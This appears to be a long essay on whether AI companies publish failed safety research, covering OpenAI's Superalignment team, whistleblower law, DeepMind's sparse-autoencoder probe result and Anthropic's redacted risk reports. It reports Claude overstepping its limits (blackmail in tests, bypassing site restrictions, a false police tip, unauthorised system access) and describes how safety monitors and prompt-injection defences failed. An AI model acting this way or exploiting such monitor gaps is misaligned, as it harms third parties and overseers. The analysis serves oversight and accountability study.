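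A finding that AI destroys jobs can embarrass the company that releases it, as a failed project can. If Cunningham was right, concern for its reputation influenced what OpenAI published in a field where nobody could seriously claim that the results were dangerous. There is less evidence that this happened with safety research, and it consists mostly of Adler's experience and the former policy researcher's remark.

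### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. In May 2024, both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said the team had mostly been free to publish.

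OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from December 2023, examined whether people could supervise an AI smarter than themselves. As a stand-in, the researchers trained a GPT-4-class model on answers from a much weaker GPT-2-class model. With an added training technique, the strong model reached roughly GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, well above the weaker model. Results were much poorer at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task of the reward model in RLHF. The paper reported this openly and warned that RLHF might work badly on superhuman systems without further research. The team also released code.

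In June 2024, after the team had broken up, OpenAI released a large study of sparse autoencoders, with Sutskever and Leike still among its authors. The researchers reported that when they replaced some of GPT-4's internal numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI let them publish this result even though it was unflattering to a method they were promoting.

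So reviewers let some disappointing results into the team's papers, but each appeared alongside a new method that partly worked. A project that produced no such method would have been a harder test of whether reviewers would allow publication, and the papers can't show how many such projects there were.

The team's former members and their colleagues have spoken mainly about the company's priorities. Fortune (2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that of about 30 people working on AGI safety, only about 16 were left by August 2024. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. These remarks help explain why people left, but they do not identify which lines of research had stopped working.

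OpenAI had promised at least 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Press reports said that the team never received it, and OpenAI later answered that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. This dispute makes it harder to tell whether any idea the team abandoned was bad or whether the team lacked the computing power to test it.

It is unclear whether any former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team has published a retrospective on the whole programme. A useful one would list the projects the team dropped before producing a paper, with the model sizes and computing power used in each. Conjecture published something similar while it was still operating, and its leaders had the authority to release it, but Superalignment's former leaders have left OpenAI and would need its permission.

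### Would whistleblower law protect a failure report?

Whistleblower laws can override a confidentiality agreement, so in principle they could help a researcher who wants to reveal a failure. The most relevant law is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

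The law, as published by FindLaw, bars these developers from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping human control.

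Most failed safety research comes nowhere near revealing a catastrophic risk. But a failure could be reportable if the company were still relying on the method. Suppose a team discovers that the monitor meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons misses most dangerous requests, and the company releases the model anyway. A covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the release created a catastrophic risk could report it, and the failed test would be the main evidence.

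The law could also help if the company had misled the public about the method. It forbids the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how they manage them. According to LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee, "covered" or not, may report such a statement to the authorities and is protected from retaliation for doing so. A researcher who knew that a safeguard had failed in testing could therefore report a published claim that it worked.

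SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It does not give a right to publish a paper or a blog post. An official might act on the report, but another research group about to try the same method would not hear of it.

The protection has other gaps. It is unclear who is covered, although LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably are. Contractors, whom companies often use to test models, generally are not. The definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees, who are the most likely to write a retrospective. California can fine a company only $10,000 per violation of its whistleblower protections, though an employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments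 had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover contractors and former employees as well as current ones. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley also tried to rush the Act through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Connecticut has adopted its own whistleblower protections, according to Tam's survey of the new rules, *United States*.

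The federal bill would make it easier to report a failed safeguard. It would do little to help a researcher who spent two years on a theory that led nowhere, because an unused theory does not put anyone in danger.

OpenAI's rules are broader than California's in one respect. The policy OpenAI (2026) published in January lists "gaps in alignment" among the safety concerns that staff may raise and sets no threshold of deaths or damage, so an employee could use it to report that an alignment method did not work. The compliance team would consult experts and could pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. The policy describes this process as a way to make informed decisions, not as a formal investigation.

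Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling the company first. But the policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and mentions protection for public disclosure only in an appendix on the European Union. The law there may protect someone who goes public after the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or who reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or obvious.

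The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports staff who raise concerns, reviewed the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It noted that the policy had grown from three pages to 13 and judged it the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. But it found nothing to establish that employees could go to court to enforce the policy's promises against retaliation, beyond what the law already required.

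These protections all depend on danger or wrongdoing, so they help people less in reporting more harmless failures. OpenAI could fill much of this gap without changing its position on trade secrets if it let former staff submit failure reports on dropped projects, promised an answer within a few months, and refused only where it could identify a secret or a security risk.

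## Google DeepMind: an embargo and a published negative result

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, has tightened its publication rules, largely for commercial reasons. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was delaying some papers by six months and was reluctant to release research that made its Gemini models look bad. In late March, the company's interpretability team had published a detailed account of how a method it had invested heavily in performed worse than a much simpler one. The new rules therefore did not block every negative result, but the details of this one suggest which kinds they are likely to block.

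### The rules the Financial Times described

The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic". *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals before publishing. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or showed Gemini's weaknesses compared with rival models.

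Some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists sensitive information about Gemini and unflattering comparisons with competitors among DeepMind's reasons for refusing publication. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily says the company did not want to appear "hostile". That is an odd reason to withhold a security flaw, since the people at risk are the rival's users, though a company can report the flaw to its rival privately.

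DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. It acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to the 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other big AI laboratory. The scientists were anonymous and some had left unhappy, but DeepMind did not contradict their main point in its reply.

A current researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design. This history is the best commercial argument for the new rules, because Google gave away the foundation of its strongest competitor's products. Publishing a failed safety method is very different from publishing the Transformer design, but if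 the method counts as strategic, the rules delay its publication by the same six months.

A delay can remove much of a failure report's value. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a report saved nine researcher-months by dissuading other groups from trying the same idea. If those groups would have started at an even rate over the following year, a six-month embargo halves the saving to four and a half. The approval process can also affect which results researchers write up. One anonymous scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer". A researcher who expects a struggle over every paper will probably save the effort for a success.

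### What staff can say after they leave

Until recently, Google DeepMind's British contracts also barred staff from ever criticising the company, even after they left. In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work drew attention to the clause. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, posted the wording from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and complained that it made no exception for legally protected disclosures.

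International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifelong part for new hires but has not changed existing contracts. British law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime or a danger to health. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, disclosing an ordinary failed experiment would rarely qualify.

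Some of the British staff also have non-compete clauses. *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, from heise online, describes terms that bar people from joining a rival for up to a year while Google keeps paying them. Researchers who change jobs know a good deal about what doesn't work, so these clauses slow the informal spread of that knowledge as well as of trade secrets.

### When safety knowledge is worth money

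The self-driving car industry shows more clearly why a company might treat knowledge of its own failures as an asset. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who worked on autonomous vehicle design and used crash and near-crash records in their jobs. All saw benefits in sharing such records. One described the waste in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many companies' cars collect "the same data over and over". But most were unwilling to make their own company's data public.

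Most of the interviewees already protected people's privacy by blurring faces in their footage, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be an excuse. The interviewees were more afraid that rivals would learn how the company built its cars. Crash data can reveal how a company defines danger and organises its machine learning, where its cars tend to fail, and who might be legally liable.

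One team used a person lying on the ground as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. Anyone who saw the team's data could copy the idea. An engineering manager at another company described going through every image its model had got wrong, working out why, adding similar images to the training set and testing again. In that process, engineers use the failures they have explained to improve the model. The company employed 600 to 700 people to label its data.

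The study is small, and Sandhaus and colleagues recruited participants through personal networks. They think this may have favoured people who were more willing than most to discuss company practices, so the industry as a whole may be even more secretive than the study suggests.

Like crash data, an AI company's log of dangerous requests that got past its filters shows where the product is weak, and a competitor could train on it. A finding that an interpretability tool did worse than a simple classifier doesn't expose a product's weaknesses or give competitors training data. The commercial motive for secrecy should therefore be strongest for failures close to a product and weak for failures of research tools, even though both count as safety research.

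Sandhaus and colleagues propose that car companies contribute dangerous scenarios to a shared simulator without revealing the models that handle them. An AI company could similarly describe the kinds of request a failed filter missed while keeping the filter private.

### The test that sparse autoencoders failed

The interpretability team's negative result concerned sparse autoencoders, the tool that Kantamneni and colleagues tested at about the same time. The autoencoder approximates a model's internal list of numbers for a token, $x$, as a sum of fixed directions $d_i$, usually called features:

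$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is. Training pushes almost all of these values to zero for any given token.

A linear probe skips this step. It uses labelled examples to learn one weight for each number in $x$, so that the weighted sum is high for, say, harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The probe is "dense" because it can use every number in $x$. A sparse probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's features, sometimes just one.

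Smith and colleagues thought sparse probes might outperform dense ones on unfamiliar data. A dense probe can learn accidental patterns that hold only in the training set, and a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less prone to this. They did not expect sparse probes to do better on familiar data, because a dense probe can fit its training examples very closely.

The team tested the idea on a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. The training set had 4,046 examples, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. A second, unfamiliar set had 3,850 examples that came from different sources and used different jailbreaks. For both sets, the team also made harmless prompts that looked harmful. Some in the training set asked only how many words a harmful request contained, and some in the unfamiliar set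 asked the model to repeat one in capital letters.

The dense probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 means that it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes on a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and handled new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team had predicted the opposite.

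The original autoencoders were trained on ordinary text rather than conversations, which might have put them at a disadvantage, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed only about half the gap, and retraining them from scratch on chats did no better.

The researchers also trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's approximation of $x$ instead of on $x$ itself, which helped to locate the problem. The table shows how much the score fell.

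| Examples | Loss with the original autoencoder | Loss after fine-tuning on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar examples | 0.048 | 0.039 |

In both columns, the loss is tiny on familiar data and more than 15 times larger on unfamiliar data. So the autoencoder seems to discard information that hardly matters for familiar prompts but matters more for unfamiliar ones, where a safety monitor is most needed.

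The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. They acknowledged that the corrections slightly favoured the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same false clues. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in datasets without using autoencoders.

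### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations but could not choose between them. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some altogether. It may also represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. The first explanation would suggest a basic flaw in the approach, while better training might fix the problem in the second.

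MIRI's leaders were in a similar position in 2020, with several possible causes and no way to decide among them. But outsiders could investigate DeepMind's failure. The team had used Gemma 2 9B, whose weights anyone can download, and had already released the original autoencoders. Much of the data came from public collections, although the unfamiliar set included some internal chat data, so an exact repeat would be difficult.

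The team cut back its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, at least temporarily, partly because other groups had reported negative results when using them to remove knowledge from models or steer model behaviour. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, also gave weight to the method's known defects and to how contrived most of its successes looked. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. The researchers disagreed about how much weight to give their own experiment.

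They cautioned that they had tested only one kind of task, and that it is extremely hard to distinguish a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the research if somebody made progress on the core problems. But they suspected that the field had invested too much in the method.

### Objections

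Other researchers soon disputed what the experiment had tested. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that cope better with unfamiliar data. He thought the experiment tested a general claim about interpretability, that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few human concepts. He was grateful for the result but thought the team had misidentified its cause. He also thought researchers had often chosen practical tests where interpretability was unlikely to help.

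A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the comparison unfairly favoured probes trained on labelled examples. Such a probe learns the dataset's concept of harm directly, while the autoencoder finds whatever concepts the model uses, and the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the dataset's. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request.

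Nanda answered that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so if a linear probe can do it and an autoencoder can't, that counts against the autoencoder whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts.

Nanda's argument is stronger for someone choosing a monitoring tool today, and Marks's is stronger for someone deciding whether to keep studying autoencoders, because doing worse than other methods on an unsuitable test is weak evidence about what else autoencoders could be used for. Marks later accepted part of the team's case, agreeing that many people had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts and had good reason to be disappointed.

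This debate depended on the third and fourth levels of disclosure. If Google DeepMind had announced only that autoencoders had disappointed it, as MIRI did with its programme, Marks could not have argued that the test measured something else, and other groups might have drawn too broad a conclusion.

### Why this result came out

Nobody at Google DeepMind has publicly explained why the company allowed the post or whether the post had to pass the same review as a paper. Several features of the work would have made it easy to approve.

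The result did not involve Gemini, implied nothing about a product that customers pay for, and revealed nothing about how Google builds its best models. The post also included some good news, since the team expected that linear probes could monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

Secrecy would also have achieved very little. Kantamneni and colleagues had already published a similar result, and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting deception. A rival could have read either to learn whether autoencoders made good probes. An embargo would have delayed Google DeepMind's account until about September 2025 without concealing the main finding.

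The informal format kept the effort low. The researchers described the post as a set of "snippets" that they did not think would make a good paper, and they published it with two reminders to add missing links still in the text. One snippet proposed a change to how autoencoders learn. When a reader questioned whether the change was well founded, a member of the team replied that they would probably have checked it more carefully if they were continuing the research, but thought it better to release it than not. Giving up a line of work can thus make researchers more willing to share what remains, provided they have somewhere informal to publish it.

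Another comment on the post describes results that had no such outlet. A researcher recalled that a 2023 project had compared simple ways of finding concepts inside models, including linear probes, and that the results had appeared only as one figure in a much larger paper. No secrecy rule was involved, but the researcher thought the results should probably have received more attention.

### What happened next

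LessWrong's moderators promoted the post to the front page, praising both the negative result and the team's explanation of how it had changed its plans. The post's influence on other groups is hard to judge because several papers supporting the same conclusion appeared around the same time. Most negative results probably influence research this way, alongside similar findings.

In December 2025 the team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer models. It would instead choose problems that mattered for safety and measure its progress on practical tasks. Autoencoders kept a smaller role, and Google DeepMind released a new set of them for its Gemma 3 models that month. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, from January 2026, describes work on linear probes and related methods that led Google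 to use such probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

That paper also reports that existing probes for Gemini performed badly on prompts much longer than those they were trained on, and the researchers designed new probes to deal with this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, from May 2025, reports that several defences against hidden instructions looked effective until attackers adapted to them. Google DeepMind published it weeks after the Financial Times story, so the company does not suppress every report of a weakness in Gemini.

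However, both papers offered a remedy alongside the failure, as OpenAI's Superalignment papers did. The autoencoder post, by contrast, reported that a method had been outperformed and that the team was putting less effort into it. A comparable report on Gemini would describe a safeguard that Google tried, could not fix and abandoned. The company has more reason to withhold such a report, because it could make the product look bad and save competitors from making the same mistake.

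Google was also slow to publish routine safety documentation for Gemini at the time. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. A spokesperson said on 2 April 2025 that one was "forthcoming", but Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that it had still not appeared a week later. By August, British lawmakers were accusing the company of a breach of trust over the delay. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) also reports the complaint that the card, once published, gave no substantive detail about outside testing. Google answered that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

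A late model card makes unpublished research failures harder to notice, although the two are separate problems. Without a detailed account of which safeguards a company tested, outsiders can't tell which ones it tried and dropped.

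## Anthropic: unfavourable results, redactions and outside reviewers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a good deal of research that shows Claude behaving badly. It has also begun letting outside reviewers read passages redacted from its public risk reports and asking them whether the redactions were justified. Such a reviewer could have told MIRI's donors whether the secrecy they were funding was reasonable.

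### How Anthropic decides what to publish

In a 2023 essay on its core views, Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It leans towards publishing safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a prominent staff member who said in late 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish such work even if this hurt the company commercially, though some of it stayed internal. The author's impression was that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the benefits of publishing against the risk of advancing capabilities and the commercial cost, and that it favoured publishing.

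Another senior researcher later told the same author that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams "do some calculus", weighing a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These are informal remarks by two unnamed people, but they are consistent with each other, and neither person mentioned a blocked paper.

That trade-off probably makes researchers less likely to write up failures, since a failure takes about as long to write up as a success and seems less likely to interest anyone. So a company can leave its staff free to publish and still release few reports of failures.

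The line between safety and capabilities also matters more under a policy like this. A commenter on the post pointed out that scalable oversight, which is research on how to supervise AI on tasks people can't easily check, is quite useful for capabilities too. If Anthropic classifies such a project as capabilities work, the public may never learn the results.

Openness about unfavourable results can hurt a company commercially. When Anthropic reported that in tests Claude had blackmailed people and contacted the authorities, many news articles vilified the model, and one reader of the post thought the company was being punished for its openness. Another thought Anthropic had presented the behaviour as a feature. A third replied by quoting the company's documentation, which uses the phrase "concerning extremes" to describe Claude locking users out of systems and emailing the police and the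 press.

Anthropic's interpretability team has at least reduced the effort of publishing small results. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) collects early ideas and minor points. The team says it will probably never turn these into papers, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This format suits small negative results that would otherwise stay in someone's notes.

### Three unfavourable reports from 2026

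*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), one of Anthropic's more useful failure reports, followed from the blackmail tests. In those tests, the model faced a fictional dilemma, such as learning that engineers were about to shut it down. The paper found that an obvious remedy, training on similar dilemmas, improved older Claude models' scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour.

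Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the study, reports that training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. Training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3 percent. The researchers also tried training text in which users face ethical dilemmas and the model advises them. About 3 million tokens of this text worked as well as 85 million tokens imitating the test, and the improvement carried over better to other situations.

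This reaches the third level of the four-level scale because the comparison offers a reason for the failure: the model learned what to do in one kind of story without learning why. It only partly meets the fourth level because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the training on the same models, whereas they could repeat much of Google DeepMind's autoencoder test. The failed method also appeared alongside methods that worked, as did the failures in OpenAI's Superalignment papers. Anthropic may have tried other methods and dropped them without finding anything better, but outsiders have no list of its projects to check.

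In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of the interpretability team acknowledged in an update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update offered no remedy. Anthropic relies on this whole class of methods, so its release of the update is more surprising than its release of a single disappointing experiment.

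The judgement alone reaches only the second level. Another developer would want to know which training runs had failed to carry over, on what size of model, and how the team measured the failure. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep such data private, which would show competitors how it trains Claude.

The third report concerned accidents rather than a research project. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a limit on one of its tools. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

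On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police, whose system had marked it as spam, publicly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

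Secrecy explains little of that delay. Anthropic apparently did not know about the tip for 72 days, and it published its report 11 days after finding out. The police were still entitled to complain, because a company that runs a model on live websites should notice what the model does there. But the remedy for slow detection is better monitoring, and a disclosure rule would have changed nothing before 28 September.

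The report reaches the third level because it gives some causes for these accidents. For example, Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations and some of the detail because the organisations asked it to and because the information would expose weaknesses in their systems. This claim of hazard is fairly strong because it identifies who could be harmed, Anthropic told each government agency involved, and the danger largely ends once the agencies fix their sites.

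### Redacted reports and the people who read the rest

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities. Under it, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months with its assessment of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot version in October and concluded that the risk of Claude acting on its own in ways that led to catastrophe was very low but not quite negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, the testing nonprofit. Anthropic (2025) described the reviews as a trial of a possible future "accountability process".

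By 2026 Anthropic had explained its redactions in a risk report issued under the third version of the policy. It said it removes text from the public version if the text might make AI easier to misuse, or might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic lets an internal team that challenges its safety arguments, technical staff more broadly and some external reviewers read the full text, and asks them all to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

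This is franker than Conjecture's written policy, which did not mention trade secrets. But deciding whether to redact something for commercial reasons means weighing the harm to Anthropic from publishing it against the benefit to the public. An outside opinion is more valuable on that decision than on whether to remove a recipe for misuse, which almost everyone would agree to remove.

Readers without that opinion learn very little from a redaction. In the contents list of an early 2026 risk report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted". Readers can tell from the list that the appendix exists, but not what it is about or whether Anthropic hid it because it was dangerous or commercially sensitive.

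Preparing material for an outside reviewer can expose problems before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

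The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

No nonprofit can read 481 million transcripts, so an outside reviewer depends on what the company selects and on automated searches that the company designs. In this case, Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

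Independence is another difficulty. Anthropic asked METR to review the pilot, and Anthropic staff wrote the document under review. Asking reviewers to comment on redactions is a weaker check than letting them overrule redactions. METR also needs the cooperation of AI companies to do its work, which may discourage criticism. It may well be blunt anyway, but a company that dislikes a review can choose another reviewer next time.

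### Could reviewers check failed research too?

Risk reports will omit many failed projects because they cover the models a company has and the safeguards it relies on. A method abandoned two years ago is irrelevant to how dangerous the company's current model is. A reviewer may therefore find every redaction justified without learning that the abandoned project existed.

The arrangement could cover failed research if a company also kept a list of its safety projects. The company would have to list each project at the start, as the grant programme for survey experiments did, because people who draw up a list afterwards tend to forget the embarrassing ones. When a project ended without a paper, its team would write a page on what it had tried, on what size of model, and why it stopped. The company would publish these pages with redactions, and an outside reviewer would read them all in full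 and publish an opinion on what was missing.

*On closed-door AI safety research* makes a similar proposal. Auditors would sign a nondisclosure agreement, get full access to a company's safety research, and certify that the company met a basic standard of openness. The company would not have to publish everything.

The time needed looks small. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a full failure report took one researcher-month and saved other groups nine. If a single page takes a day and saves only a tenth as much time, it still saves other groups 0.9 researcher-months, or about 19 working days.

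Evasion is a bigger problem than cost. The same post warns that if a law required companies to publish safety research, they might relabel it as capabilities work or do less of it. Companies could avoid a voluntary list just as easily, and neither the reviewer nor the public would know about a project left off it. Random interviews with research staff would help if their contracts allowed them to answer.

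A single reviewer is also a poor substitute for many critics. METR could confirm that an experiment had failed and that describing it would be safe, but it would be less likely to notice that the experiment had tested the wrong thing. Sam Marks made that criticism of DeepMind's autoencoder probes after reading the published details. Outside review is therefore better for judging whether a claim of hazard is honest than for working out why a project failed.

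Companies already have one private channel for sharing information. By March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed an agreement, drafted by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. Nothing public suggests that the agreement covers safety methods, successful or failed, and newcomers would be outside it even if it did.

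### A specific hazard: weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic's work on cryptography in 2026 shows how a company can keep findings more or less secret depending on how dangerous they are. The research didn't fail, since the models found the attacks they were searching for. But Anthropic handled each of three sets of findings differently, and outsiders can compare its reasons.

| Made public | Finding | Threat to systems in use | What Anthropic released |
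|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Better attacks on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher | None | Detailed account of both attacks |
| 30 November | A quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers | None at present | Papers and proofs, two weeks after sharing drafts with outside cryptographers |
| 5 December, with OpenAI | Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Serious, but not immediate | That the weaknesses exist, what kind they are and how to respond |

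Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) could describe the July attacks openly because nobody was relying on the cryptographic schemes. The designers of HAWK, one of the schemes, withdrew it from a US standards competition the next day.

The November delay was more controversial. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of 21 academic and industry cryptographers, judged that against current standards the attack would take vastly more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Meanwhile, rumours had spread that AI had broken encryption. Elliot Glazer, a critic quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's timeline *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thought weeks of secrecy about a harmless result had caused "unnecessary panic". Mallory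 Knodel, in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), instead blamed the commentators and wished everyone had waited for the disclosure.

Glazer was right that the result was harmless, but someone had to establish that first, and two weeks is a short time to check new mathematics. Two Anthropic researchers had needed nearly a month to become confident in the July attack on AES, which Claude had developed in about a week.

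In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms, but they told people to move to the new post-quantum standards, which don't share the weaknesses. They planned to move their own systems by the first half of 2027.

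An outsider can follow this reasoning without knowing the secret. The possible victims are people whose encrypted data an attacker could read, the harm needs only someone who learns the method, and most of the danger will pass as systems change over. The government's call for a faster transition supports the companies' account. A bare claim that some research is an "infohazard" offers no such details or outside support. MIRI could not have been so specific because it feared uses of its theory that nobody had yet imagined, but this also made its claim hard for outsiders to assess.

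The December statement is less convincing about the companies' decision to also withhold the exact dates of their discoveries. The dates would probably not help an attacker much, and without them outsiders cannot check the companies' assurance that they told the government promptly. The companies did not promise to publish the methods once the transition is over. They could deposit dated papers now for later release, much as nuclear physicists did in 1940.

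The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), published the day before the statement, she supported careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and defenders need time to respond, but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that cryptography is strong because of decades of open inquiry and determined attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although many cryptographers without such an interest would agree with her.

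Her point about containment also limits how long secrecy can be useful. If rivals are likely to find the same weaknesses, withholding them allows time for repairs, and the case for secrecy weakens as the repairs are made. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to a failed safety method that nobody uses, because there is nothing to repair.

Cryptographers also want to hear about failures. CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort had gone into each. CIRG member Chris Peikert had already called for companies to publish unsuccessful attacks. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports his argument that uncertainty about what AI can break makes it harder to decide which schemes to trust. Anthropic's lattice papers provided some of this information. The company reported that it had found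 no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on those built on unstructured lattices. CIRG considered the results meaningful evidence that systems built on unstructured lattices are secure.

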